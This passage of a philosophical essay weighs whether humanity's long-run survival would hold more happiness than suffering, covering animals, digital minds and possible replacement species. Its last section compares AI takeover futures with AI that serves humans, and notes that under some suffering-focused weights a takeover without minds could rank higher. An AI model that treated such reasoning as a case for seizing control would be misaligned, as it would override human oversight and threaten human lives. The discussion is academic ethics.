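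Those numbers are invented, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model behaves the same way. Its result is positive when they weight beings by neuron count, because happy people dominate the total, but negative when they weight them by the square root of neuron count, because suffering wild animals then dominate.

The evidence about humans is fairly encouraging. In nearly every country, more than half of people say they are very happy or rather happy, and Americans asked at random moments rated their happiness at 65 out of 100 on average. Suicide accounts for only 1.7 percent of deaths in the United States, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may stay alive for their families or because they fear a failed attempt or hell. Natural selection would also favour a strong will to live even in creatures with miserable lives. And we can't learn much from an average about the worst-off,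 whose suffering might be intense enough to outweigh everyone else's contentment.

People do not seem to have become much happier, even where living standards have risen. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, points out that happiness in the American General Social Survey has barely changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still expect improvement, because a society can spend more on mental health once it has dealt with its more basic problems, and genetic design or virtual reality might eventually raise people's happiness directly.

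Farmed animals lower the total. About 93 percent of them live on factory farms, in conditions that Brauner and Grosse-Holz think probably make their lives not worth living. The book *Compassion by the Pound* rates the lives of pigs and caged hens as negative, but those of beef cattle, dairy cows and even broiler chickens as positive. Other experts disagree, especially about broilers, which may spend their last two weeks in pain because their joints cannot support their weight.

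Wild animals are the biggest uncertainty. Most belong to small species that have huge numbers of offspring, nearly all of which die soon after birth, often painfully. If these animals feel much in their short lives, nature may contain more suffering than happiness. But researchers know very little about how such animals experience their lives, and people can easily go wrong by imagining themselves in the animals' place.

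The extrapolation therefore doesn't settle whether happiness would outweigh suffering. It also relies on guesses about how many insects settlers would take with them and whether people would ever improve wild animals' lives, and different guesses can reverse the result again. A longer record might not help much. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use 10,000 years of civilisation and 200 years of industry to forecast perhaps 500 million years on Earth and far longer elsewhere. Someone in 1921 who correctly predicted a century of moral progress would probably have missed factory farming. The extrapolation also leaves out digital minds, which would run on computers, might have experiences, and could outnumber all other minds.

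### What future agents would want

The second forecast starts from the fact that better technology helps people get what they want. If this continues, what the future contains will depend on the preferences of whoever holds power. Other-regarding preferences, which are about how the world should be even where it doesn't affect whoever holds them, matter most for everyone else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare these with the moral preferences we would have after long, well-informed reflection.

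- *Parallel preferences:* future agents value what we would value.
- *Orthogonal preferences:* they value things that leave us cold, and what we value leaves them cold.
- *Anti-parallel preferences:* they value exactly what we would find bad.

Future agents who care about ethics would probably be more intelligent than we are, know more about what other beings experience and have more time to think. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect these agents' conclusions to overlap with ours. Agents who don't reflect might value almost anything, but very few possible values are the exact opposite of ours. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no aversion to flourishing lives, just as we have no aversion to paperclips.

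Competition might eliminate concern for others altogether, since a selfish agent can cooperate when doing so benefits it and save its resources when kindness doesn't. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that long-run competition selects for patience instead of selfishness. An altruist who wants to do good in the distant future also has reason to survive and gather resources now. The researcher Carl Shulman adds that altruists would have only a very slight disadvantage in a race to settle space. Tomasik thinks altruism might survive but gives the theory less weight. Humane values have little control over the world today, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

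Some people want others to suffer, out of hatred, sadism or a desire for revenge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think many more people wish others well, though they admit this is hard to measure. They also think laws tend to enlarge the majority's advantage. If 5 percent of a society wants to torment some powerless group and 95 percent wants to protect it, laws against cruelty will often keep the share who torment the group below 5 percent.

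The greater danger is harm as a side effect. Factory farming exists because people want meat, and slavery existed because owners wanted wealth. Neither requires anyone to value suffering for its own sake. Powerful agents would probably be safe from such harm, since they could protect their own interests and a civilisation that survived long enough to settle space has probably learned to cooperate. But these agents might create far larger numbers of powerless beings, such as animals for other planets or digital minds for work, experiments and entertainment.

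If the agents were indifferent to these beings, the beings' welfare would depend on what such minds feel by default. For evolved animals, the default may be bad. Shulman suggests that animals escape from pain quickly but prolong pleasure, so a pain has to be more intense to teach an equally strong lesson. A single injury can also deprive an animal of all its future offspring, a loss no single meal could make up for. Boredom stops animals from repeating a pleasure uselessly, and there is less need for a similar limit on pain. Engineers could design digital minds without these features. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even slight concern for the minds' welfare would lead engineers to do so if happy workers cost little more than miserable ones.

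### The argument from extremes

The largest effects may come from minds that exist only to feel happiness or suffering. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as physically possible, and dolorium is its counterpart for suffering. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits Shulman with both words. Such matter could produce feeling far more efficiently than any ordinary brain, because a human body uses only about 20 percent of its energy on the brain, part of that on conscious experience, and a still smaller share on the most intense moments.

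If so, a civilisation could spend nearly all its resources on aims that don't concern us and still create enough happiness with the rest to outweigh the suffering its neglect caused. Dolorium could outweigh everything else in the same way, but hardly anyone wants to create it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on aims parallel to ours as on aims opposed to ours, though they call the inputs to their calculation wild guesses.

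Survival can have a positive expected value even if most futures are bad. Suppose the future has a 1 percent chance of containing a million units of happiness, a 0.01 percent chance of containing a million units of suffering, and otherwise contains 100 units of suffering. The future is then 99 percent likely to be bad, but expected happiness is 10,000 units and expected suffering is only about 199, so total utilitarians should want humanity to survive. Survival would have a negative expected value only if a unit of suffering counted more than about 50 times as much as a unit of happiness.

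The argument is strong if its inputs are right. Present human motives give some reason to think that people are more likely to create happiness deliberately than suffering, but hardly any reason to pick a ratio of 100 to 1 over 5 to 1. The example also assumes that the best futures contain no suffering. If they contained one unit of suffering for every ten of happiness, and suffering counted ten times as much, they would have no net value, however large they were.

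Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that space settlement looks positive on most views that value welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them, and negative only on relatively strong suffering-focused views. This second forecast is more useful than extrapolation because it can account for digital minds and new technology, but its result depends on the motives of beings who don't exist yet.

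### Whether technology makes kindness cheaper

Human indifference would be less alarming if the easiest way to do things usually caused no suffering. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (West, 2017) presents the argument for this, which changed West's mind when an acquaintance made it to him.

West had seen technology as part of the problem. Chickens had to go outdoors to get vitamin D until synthetic vitamins let farmers keep them inside for life. Antibiotics then let farmers pack the birds so tightly that each has a space about two thirds the size of a sheet of paper. The United States kills about ten billion farmed land animals a year for a population of about 320 million people.

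His acquaintance answered that people are cruel out of laziness, not malice. They choose cruelty when it is the easiest way to get something else, and it may not stay the easiest. Growing meat without an animal should eventually take less effort than raising one, and a machine that feels nothing should be better at harvesting cocoa than an enslaved person. Trucks have already replaced horses and mules on farms. Some people also pay extra for slave-free chocolate or for meat they believe is less cruel, while West knows of no large group that pays extra for more cruelty. More people should therefore choose the kinder option as it becomes easier.

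Several readers doubted that the easiest solution would be free of suffering. Someone who wanted to play a realistic historical character might find it easiest to fill a simulated world with conscious people. Suffering might also help minds to learn, or be an easy way to motivate or punish them. Another reader questioned whether "lazy" was the right word for farmers who had put work into rebuilding their chicken houses to give each bird less space.

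The amount of suffering can grow even if its share shrinks. If the share of miserable lives fell from 10 percent to 0.1 percent while the population grew a millionfold, the number of miserable lives would grow 10,000-fold. West claims that the net balance of happiness and suffering will improve, which could still happen in that case. But the growth in misery may matter more to someone who gives suffering a high weight or holds a lexical view.

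His argument is strongest where suffering is a side effect of producing something else, as on a farm, and doesn't apply where people want the conscious mind itself. It also gives little reason to expect people to help wild animals, since leaving them alone takes less effort. Machines that feel nothing would replace happy workers as well as miserable ones, so a very efficient future might contain little happiness or suffering.

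### Where the suffering could come from

Anthis collects the main arguments on each side, several of which come in opposing pairs.

| Reasons to expect a good future | Reasons to expect a bad future |
|---|---|
| Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a terrible record of harming one another and animals |
| People mostly want good things, and technology helps them get what they want | People also want power, status and novelty, often at others' expense |
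| Evolution can favour altruism | Evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Beings that can suffer may have the power to protect themselves | Beings that can suffer may have no such power |
| Agents benefit from cooperation | Agents can gain by threatening to create suffering |
| If there are objective moral truths, future beings may discover them and act on them | People can remain unhappy however rich they become |

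The amount of suffering depends largely on whether the beings that can suffer also have power. Cooperation protects those who have something to offer or can refuse to take part. A digital mind that someone else created and has always controlled may have nothing to offer and no way to refuse, and people may feel little sympathy for one that is small or strange. Farmed animals are already in that position. Designers might avoid the problem by building workers that cannot suffer, but only if the capacity for suffering turns out not to be useful.

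Animal farming may end, since alternatives could make it uneconomic. Wild animals are a more lasting concern, because space settlers might use them to make other planets habitable or run detailed simulations of them. Even a remote possibility could be important because of the scale. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of creating a million planets with as much wildlife as Earth adds one Earth's worth of wildlife in expectation.

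The people who spread wildlife might be benevolent and simply value untouched nature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see room for compromise with them, because people who love nature want ecosystems and don't value animal suffering in itself. Biotechnology might one day allow ecosystems with much less pain. But many people, including some who refuse to eat animals, dislike intervening in nature, so humanity might not create such ecosystems even if it could.

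Conflict could also give agents a reason to cause extreme suffering deliberately. Anthis imagines someone threatening to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over part of its territory in space. Compassionate agents would be especially vulnerable to such threats. A successful threat never has to be carried out, and a firm commitment not to give in could remove the reason for making one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such conflicts to use few resources because they leave everyone worse off. But wars also leave most people worse off, and states still fight them when they misjudge each other or cannot trust each other's promises.

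Malevolent rulers might cause suffering without any strategic reason. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention a powerful and malicious autocracy as an unlikely but serious danger. Past dictators died and their successors could change course, but advanced AI or much longer lifespans might keep one person's values in force indefinitely. Even without a tyrant, people might create suffering minds for war games, scientific experiments, revenge or religion, all of which Anthis lists. AI systems that took power from humans could cause suffering in many of the same ways.

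### When good intentions are not enough

A future that followed the values we would hold on reflection could still be bad on a suffering-focused view. Cultures that think more life is better are likely to spread further than others, so the dominant values in a settled universe may favour creating vast populations. People with these values could be kind and still accept some terrible lives in order to create many good ones. People make a milder version of this choice when they have children, knowing that any child might suffer badly.

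This limits what parallel preferences can show. They make the future good for someone whose values, on reflection, allow happiness to make up for suffering. Someone who thinks no happiness can make up for the worst suffering may expect future agents to share most of humanity's values and find that prospect frightening. The guess of 40 to 1 has the same problem, because it compares resources used to help with resources used to harm. If "helping" includes filling galaxies with people, some of it creates suffering.

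Great value may also be harder to create than great suffering. On some views, a life is very good only if it combines many things, such as love, knowledge, freedom and contact with reality, whereas agony is terrible on its own. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world of intense but mindless pleasure might be good but not very good, while a world of intense physical pain would be very bad. Many people would likewise refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give them any experiences they liked.

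If these people are right, hedonium is worth much less than the argument from extremes assumes. A civilisation would have to support societies of people with real relationships and achievements, which takes far more energy than producing bare pleasure. Suppose this made the best futures in the earlier example worth 1,000 units instead of a million. The expected value of those futures would fall from 10,000 to 10, while expected suffering would stay at about 199. Survival would then look bad even to someone who gives suffering no extra weight.

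A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can set this objection aside. Others can reply that powerful agents will want complex lives for themselves and will learn to provide them using few resources. But it is inconsistent to count hedonium at full value when forecasting the best futures and then call a universe of hedonium a failure.

### Whether bliss costs as much as agony

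If happiness and suffering are both simple enough to manufacture, it matters how much energy each requires. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, asks whether hedonium could produce as much pleasure from a given amount of energy as dolorium could produce pain. The case for equal efficiency is that the evolutionary pressures that made pain so intense need not apply to engineered minds, and no known law of physics makes pain take less energy to compute than pleasure.

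Knutsson replies that even if intensely happy minds and intensely suffering minds took the same resources to run, they might not take the same resources overall. Someone first has to design and build the hardware and software, and it may be easier to make a mind that suffers intensely than one that is intensely happy. The Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether the most intense happiness can be as intense as the worst suffering. If pleasure is mostly relief, as in Gloor's account, there may be no happiness beyond contentment to match the worst agony.

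If only hedonium and dolorium matter, the break-even weight is r/e. Here r is the energy that goes into hedonium divided by the energy that goes into dolorium, and e is the suffering that dolorium produces per unit of energy divided by the happiness that hedonium produces per unit. Survival is better than extinction when the weight on suffering is below r/e. At a weight of 10 and equal efficiency, agents must use more than ten times as much energy on happiness as on suffering for survival to be better. If a unit of energy produces 100 times as much suffering as happiness, they must use more than a thousand times as much.

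Suffering created as a by-product lowers the break-even weight further. In a hypothetical example, a civilisation has 100 units of energy. It spends one unit on hedonium, which yields 1,000 units of happiness, and a small fraction of a unit on dolorium. The rest goes to ordinary activities that create no happiness and one unit of suffering per unit of energy.

| Energy for hedonium and dolorium | Suffering per unit of energy in dolorium | Total happiness | Total suffering | Break-even weight |
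|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 1,000, the same as happiness in hedonium | 1,000 | 124 | 8.1 |
| 10 to 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 199 | 5.0 |
| 40 to 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 349 | 2.9 |
| 40 to 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,599 | 0.4 |

Total utilitarians should want this civilisation to exist in the first three cases, but someone who gives suffering 10 times as much weight as happiness should prefer an empty universe in all four. The last case is bad even if happiness and suffering get equal weight, although the civilisation devotes 40 times as many resources to creating bliss as to creating agony.

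The energy question is partly ethical because the answer depends on the units chosen for pleasure and pain. Anthis treats one unit of pleasure as equal in importance to one unit of pain, so any remaining asymmetry is empirical. Whatever the units, including the same asymmetry in both e and w would count it twice.

### Published estimates

The few numerical estimates are personal judgments about different quantities. Anthis scored each argument on his list by how strongly it pointed to a good or bad future, then combined the scores in several ways and took other people's estimates into account. The total came out highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often his calculations gave each result for the future's expected value, not the chance that the future will turn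 out that way. Many of his arguments share evidence, and he warns readers against counting it twice.

While discussing the argument with a commenter named Brian, West suggested that futures alien to human values would be roughly neutral, so any chance of a future shaped by human values would make the expected value positive. Brian replied that there was perhaps an 80 percent chance or more that the future would be very alien to human values, and that such a future was about as likely to be bad as good. Together, these estimates give at least a 40 percent chance of a future with negative value. He granted that the expected value could still plausibly be positive by many people's values, though not by his own.

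If a surviving humanity had a 40 percent chance of a bad future and every other future were good, its survival could be bad in expectation even if suffering counted only moderately more than happiness. For example, if each good future contained 10 units of happiness and each bad one 10 units of suffering, survival would be bad in expectation once suffering counted more than 1.5 times as much as happiness (0.6/0.4). This threshold would be much higher if good futures contained much more happiness than bad ones contained suffering.

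Some prominent members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have privately put the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. That ratio would favour survival at almost any finite weight that people defend giving to suffering relative to happiness. But it requires extraordinary confidence, because a 1% chance of a future with as much suffering as the expected amount of happiness would by itself lower the ratio to 100 to 1.

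The chance of astronomical suffering may be considerable even if each way it could happen is unlikely. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 percent. The real ones are not independent, because a peaceful and compassionate civilisation would probably avoid most of them, so the combined chance could be lower.

An s-risk can also occur in a future that is overwhelmingly happy. If 10^35 beings were happy and 10^25 were miserable, the suffering would be astronomical, yet only about one being in ten billion would be miserable. That future would be better than an empty universe unless suffering counted at least ten billion times as much as equally intense happiness.

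## What would exist if humans were gone

In the invented example, survival brings 58.1 units of happiness and 10.5 units of suffering, and extinction leaves an empty universe. Real extinction would rarely leave the universe empty. Wild animals would probably live on, another intelligent species might evolve, extraterrestrials might settle the space that humans would have used, and AI systems might outlast us. To find what survival adds, we have to subtract the happiness and suffering that would exist without us.

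Suppose a replacement would create 5 units of happiness and 4 of suffering. Survival then adds 53.1 units of happiness and 6.5 of suffering, and the break-even weight on suffering rises from about 5.5 to about 8.2. If the replacement would instead create 12 units of suffering, survival reduces suffering by 1.5 units and still adds happiness, so it is better at every weight.

| What follows extinction | Happiness without humans | Suffering without humans | Happiness survival adds | Suffering survival adds | Break-even weight |
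|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 58.1 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| A mediocre replacement | 5 | 4 | 53.1 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| A happy replacement | 20 | 1 | 38.1 | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| A miserable replacement | 5 | 12 | 53.1 | −1.5 | None, survival is always better |

The happy replacement weakens the case for survival. If a replacement creates less suffering than humans would, it raises the break-even weight when its ratio of happiness to suffering is below 5.5 and lowers that weight when the ratio is above 5.5.

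### If all life on Earth ended

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect some life to survive human extinction unless the cause is a cosmic catastrophe, certain forms of nanotechnology, or a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

The end of all life would also end all suffering on Earth, including wild animal suffering that might otherwise continue for hundreds of millions of years. Crisp had this case in mind with his asteroid. It comes closest to the empty universe of the original example, although extraterrestrials could still arrive later. Someone who wants only to minimise suffering may therefore welcome the end of all life but regret the end of humans alone. People who think most wild animals live good lives should see the end of all life as a much greater loss than the end of humans alone.

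### If wild animals remained

Wild animals would suffer whether or not humans survived, so what matters in this case is how much humans change the amount.

Arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and shrimp, vastly outnumber vertebrates. The philosopher O’Brien (2024) puts the number of wild vertebrates at between 10^13 and 10^15, whereas there may be 10^18 insects. A 1 percent change in the number of insects would therefore be ten times the higher estimate for wild vertebrates. Mites and nematode worms could be far more numerous than insects. *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a draft post by an animal advocate, reports no good estimates of whether human activity raises or lowers the numbers of such tiny animals.

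Humans have probably reduced the number of wild animals overall. Tomasik has very cautiously suggested a decline of 5 or 10 percent. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* (2025), uses 10 percent for insects and calls it conservative, since some studies report declines of more than 75 percent. If humans vanished and insects recovered that 10 percent, about 10^17 more would be alive at any one time. Farming accounts for part of the effect. Livestock graze on 26 percent of the world's ice-free land, and in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering* Tomasik sees a strong possibility that meat production, especially beef, prevents more wild-animal suffering than it causes.

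Biodiversity loss doesn't necessarily mean there are fewer animals. The conservation organisation WWF reported in 2020 that the vertebrate populations it monitors had shrunk by 68 percent on average since 1970. But O'Brien points out that the total number of animals could have stayed the same or grown, because invasive species can replace native ones and small animals can replace large ones.

The answer also depends on which animals can suffer. Human extinction would end factory farming, and most domestic animals would die out or turn wild. If only vertebrates and a few large invertebrates such as octopuses can suffer, the suffering humans cause could outweigh the suffering they prevent in the wild. Fishing may even have increased the number of fish. If insects can suffer, wild insects are so numerous that their suffering probably outweighs all the suffering on farms, unless insect farming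 grows enormously.

#### Whether the decline would last

Ecosystems recover, and the damage humans have done could eventually lead to more insects than before. After mass extinctions, arthropods do well and biodiversity has sometimes risen above its previous level. Dangerous environments favour species that produce huge numbers of young, and warm regions have more insects than cold ones.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the damage to ecosystems will probably matter more. After the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, plankton communities were unstable for 1.8 million years, and the number of species took about 10 million years to recover. The effects of climate change should fade sooner. Much of the warming should be gone about 1,000 years after emissions reach net zero, and the rest within about 100,000 years. If people now alive kept insect numbers 1 percent lower for the next million years,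 they would prevent 10^22 years of insect life.

This evidence only weakly supports a claim about insects. The plankton study measured stability and species, not the number of animals, and the post's ranking of habitats by arthropod numbers came from ChatGPT. Bentham's Bulldog is only about 65 percent confident that humans will reduce animal suffering in the long run.

The cause of extinction also matters. A nuclear winter might devastate ecosystems along with humanity, whereas ecosystems could start recovering immediately if a virus killed only humans. But even ten million years with few animals would be short compared with the hundreds of millions of years that animals may have left.

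#### Whether wild lives are bad

O'Brien assumes that a typical wild animal lives briefly, with little or no happiness, and dies painfully. He then makes a deliberately low estimate of the total suffering. If 10^13 vertebrates die each year, and each has just one minute more of suffering than of happiness, the total is nearly 20 million years of net suffering every year. With 10^15 deaths, it is nearly two billion years.

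The philosopher Michael Plant thinks nobody can show that wild animals' lives are good or bad overall, though he doesn't deny that they suffer. In *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, he asks how many hours of eating grass would make up for five minutes of being eaten alive. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng used an evolutionary model to argue that suffering probably predominates in nature. But the model contained an error, and the corrected version doesn't show whether suffering or enjoyment predominates.

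Plant's objection matters a great deal to a total utilitarian, who should count extra wild animals as a benefit of extinction if their lives are good. It matters much less to a strict negative utilitarian, who thinks the animals' pleasure could not make up for any increase in suffering.

#### Whether humans would help

O'Brien argues that human extinction could increase wild animal suffering by freeing land for more animals, and prolong it by removing the only species that might one day be able to help them. Animals that can feel have existed for about half a billion years and have survived several mass extinctions, so they may well last until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in another billion years or so. Ending most of their suffering would probably require editing the genes of animals that produce vast numbers of young that soon die, without wrecking their ecosystems. We are at least decades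 away from knowing how to do this, but O'Brien thinks even a slim chance of success would be very valuable.

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, gives the same reason for negative utilitarians not to simply welcome human extinction. He argues that only humans or their successors could phase out suffering in the living world.

Humans might be able to help wild animals and still not do it, and even a small chance that they would spread wildlife to many other planets could outweigh a larger chance that they would end wild animals' suffering on Earth. Humans also might not need to survive to help, if they could leave behind non-sentient machines to look after the animals.

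### If another intelligent species evolved

Another technological species may have time to evolve on Earth. It might farm other animals as we do, or invent new ways of making them suffer, and it might eventually settle space.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should prefer human settlers because our own descendants are more likely to share the values we would hold after long reflection. Those values probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. Tomasik also expects human settlers to be more compassionate than those descended from other animals. However, several people who read a draft of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article thought their own considered values would not depend on being human at all.

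The possibility of a replacement matters most to people who are pessimistic about humanity. In this simplified calculation, the value of preventing extinction is

value of human settlement − p × value of replacement settlement,

where p is the probability that a replacement settles space if humans die out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that the replacement would have a lower ratio of happiness to suffering than humans would, and would probably create less of both in total.

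Suppose a pessimist called Ana expects human settlers to create 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, for a value of −20. A replacement that created the same total amount of feeling, but with half the ratio of happiness to suffering, would create 25 units of happiness and 75 of suffering, for a value of −50. If p is 50 percent, extinction is worth −25. Preventing it is worth −20 − (−25) = +5, so Ana should want humanity to survive even though she thinks its future will be bad.

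That result depends on the replacement species creating a lot of happiness and suffering. A species with very alien values might have little interest in making conscious minds. If it created only a fifth as much happiness and suffering, its settlement would be worth −10, extinction −5, and preventing extinction −15. Ana would still prefer extinction, but less strongly than before.

Chris, an optimist, has more reason to prevent extinction if he thinks humanity's replacement would be bad, and less if he thinks it would merely be less good than humanity. Using their own guesses at the numbers, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that pessimists should become considerably less negative about survival and optimists moderately less positive. Someone evenly torn between the two positions should therefore lean more towards survival.

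For a strict negative utilitarian, human extinction would be worse than survival only if humanity's replacement would create more than 1/p times as much suffering as humans would, where p is the probability that a replacement arises. If p is 50 percent, the replacement would have to create more than twice as much suffering, and if p is 10 percent, more than ten times as much. A later species would also start millions of years after us, when the expansion of the universe would have put some galaxies out of reach, so it would have to create even more suffering per galaxy to reach the same total.

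We have only one technological species to learn from. Humans have gradually extended moral concern to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. They have also built factory farms, committed genocide and shown a capacity for planned aggression that is unusual among primates. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that a well-coordinated species, such as intelligent ants, might be less likely than we are to lose control of AI, though they don't think such specific comparisons are robust. From a suffering-focused point of view, it may not be better for another species to share our values if those values include filling the universe with life.

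### If extraterrestrials settled the space

A later species on Earth could replace us only if we were gone, but extraterrestrials may already be expanding through space. If they are, human survival would partly determine who fills a region of space rather than whether anyone does.

Suppose that if humans were gone, extraterrestrials would settle 80 percent of the region humans would otherwise have settled, and would create as much suffering per galaxy as humans. Human settlement would then add only a fifth of the suffering it would add if the region would otherwise stay empty. If the extraterrestrials created 25 percent more suffering per galaxy than humans, human settlement would add none.

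Nobody knows whether 80 percent is far too high. Complex life may be so rare that humans would never meet another civilisation, but some models of expanding civilisations predict that we eventually would. If humans survive, meeting extraterrestrials could also cause suffering that neither civilisation would cause alone. The two might enslave each other, fight, or make threats that involve torturing digital minds. Humans might even wipe out a civilisation that would have created a better future than ours.

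If extraterrestrials would eventually take control of Earth whether or not humans survived, human extinction would affect wild animals only until the extraterrestrials arrived.

### Suffering that already exists elsewhere

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that the universe may already contain suffering that humans could relieve. Their stranger examples are that we might come to care about fundamental physics, discover that we live in a simulation and can affect beings outside it, or find ways to cooperate with distant agents we can never contact. They expect most of the value to come from discoveries nobody has thought of yet.

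Their rough calculation adopts a strongly suffering-focused view, on which creating happiness counts for nothing.

1. Future agents spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would share as on aims we would oppose, and each unit spent on opposed aims creates one unit of suffering. For every 100 units spent on shared aims, then, they create 2.5 units of suffering.
2. There is a 20 percent chance that the universe is already full of beings we would care about.
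3. If so, agents spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving suffering, and each unit spent relieves one unit.
4. In expectation they relieve 0.2 × 0.25 × 100 = 5 units, twice as much as they create.

The paper calls these inputs wild guesses. It calls the result an upper bound because there may not be enough suffering within reach to use up a quarter of the altruists' resources. The result also depends heavily on the ratio in the first step. At 10 to 1, agents would create 10 units of suffering and relieve only 5, and the two amounts would be equal at 20 to 1.

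Even 40 to 1 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves out suffering that agents cause as a by-product and assumes that well-meaning people would reduce suffering. Tomasik doubts this assumption. For example, he thinks that if future generations came to believe fundamental physics was sentient, they would be more likely to make it livelier, which he would oppose, than to calm it down. Rescuers who valued life for its own sake might likewise save a suffering population and then help it spread across a galaxy.

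### When minimising suffering favours survival

A strict negative utilitarian prefers whichever outcome contains less suffering, which may or may not be extinction. In the invented example, she should choose survival, with its 10.5 units of suffering, over a replacement that is certain to create 12. If the replacement might never appear, and nothing else would suffer in its absence, she should choose survival only if the replacement's probability is above 10.5/12, or 87.5 percent.

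That figure is lower if a surviving humanity would also relieve suffering elsewhere that would otherwise continue. If it relieved 3 units, it would add only 7.5 units overall, and a 62.5 percent chance of the replacement would be enough. If it relieved more than 10.5 units, she should want humanity to survive even if nothing would ever replace it.

The same reasoning applies to a lexical view with a threshold, except that the answer depends only on suffering past the threshold. If being eaten alive is past it, many wild animals already suffer that badly, and someone who holds this view could want humanity to survive because she expects humans to prevent more of these deaths than they cause.

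## Whether AI takeover would be better or worse than human survival

An AI that took over and killed every human could then settle space itself, whereas a pandemic that killed every human would leave nobody from Earth to do so unless another intelligent species evolved. The AI might fill galaxies with unfeeling machines, happy minds or miserable ones, so the value of a takeover depends on what the AI would create as well as on what humans would lose.

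Humans could also lose control without a sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, including the influence they have as voters and consumers. The future would then depend on AI systems, as it would after a takeover.

### Extinction by superintelligence

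The philosopher Émile Torres asks why it would be bad if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, caused our extinction. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct causes suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterward is also bad, because the happiness, art and science they would have gone on to create are lost. On pro-extinctionist views, that absence is better than humanity's continued existence, although nearly everyone who holds such a view condemns killing people to bring it about.

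These views differ most on the case where a superintelligence uses good arguments to convince everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years.

| View | AI persuades everyone not to have children | AI kills everyone violently |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Extremely bad, because of the suffering and the early deaths |
| Further-loss | Very bad, because the future is lost | Worse still, though the lost future may account for most of the badness |
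| Pro-extinctionist | Good | Terrible while people are dying, but the state that follows is better than survival |

Torres mostly accepts the equivalence view but still thinks a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. People who knew everyone was about to die might also feel a despair that no ordinary disaster causes, because they could not take comfort in the world going on without them.

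Under some definitions of humanity, an AI that killed and replaced us would not make humanity extinct. Nick Bostrom, for example, has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include a superintelligence we built. Torres sets such cases aside by assuming that the AI has no moral value.

Without that assumption, the AI is another possible replacement for humanity, and the happiness and suffering it would create count in the comparison too.

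### Four futures with advanced AI

Four possible futures show how the ranking depends on the weight given to suffering.

- *AI for humans.* AI does what humans want, and other beings benefit only as far as humans care about them.
- *AI for all sentient beings.* AI serves humans and also cares about animals and digital minds for their own sake.
- *Takeover without minds.* AI takes over, all humans and animals die, and nothing the AI builds can feel.
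- *Takeover with minds.* AI takes over and creates vast numbers of minds that can feel, because they are useful to it.

The amounts of suffering below are invented. They leave out suffering during the takeover itself, which would be horrific but tiny compared with what a settled universe could contain.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 20 | Weight at which it equals an empty universe |
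|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for humans | 100 | 10 | 90 | −100 | 10 |
| AI for all sentient beings | 100 | 1 | 99 | 80 | 100 |
| Takeover without minds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Takeover with minds | 20 | 30 | −10 | −580 | 0.7 |

A total utilitarian ranks AI for all sentient beings best, followed by AI for humans, takeover without minds, and takeover with minds. At a weight of 20 on suffering, takeover without minds ranks above AI for humans. At any weight above 100, it ranks first.

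On a lexical view with a threshold, the best future is the one with the least suffering past the threshold. Takeover without minds contains no such suffering, so it ranks first unless AI for all sentient beings also prevents all of it. In that case, AI for all sentient beings ranks first because it contains more happiness. AI for humans ranks above takeover with minds if it contains less suffering past the threshold.

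Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, draw a similar contrast between value systems. They think classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering if it made even more happiness possible, but would always want to avoid a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones over all time. Most people with suffering-focused views would be much less willing to accept that tradeoff.

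Someone who ranks takeover without minds above AI for humans cannot be sure of getting it, because a takeover might produce minds. At a weight of 20, AI for humans is worth −100 and takeover with minds −580, so AI for humans is better in expectation if the chance that a takeover would produce minds is above 100/580, or about 17 percent. For someone who counts only suffering, the threshold is 10/30, or about 33 percent.

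The AI's minds could also be mostly happy. If takeover with minds brought 200 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, a total utilitarian would value it at 170 and should prefer it to either future in which AI serves humans. Someone with a suffering-focused view who gives suffering 10 times the weight of happiness would value it at −100, much worse than AI for humans, which they would value at 0.

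### How an AI could cause astronomical suffering

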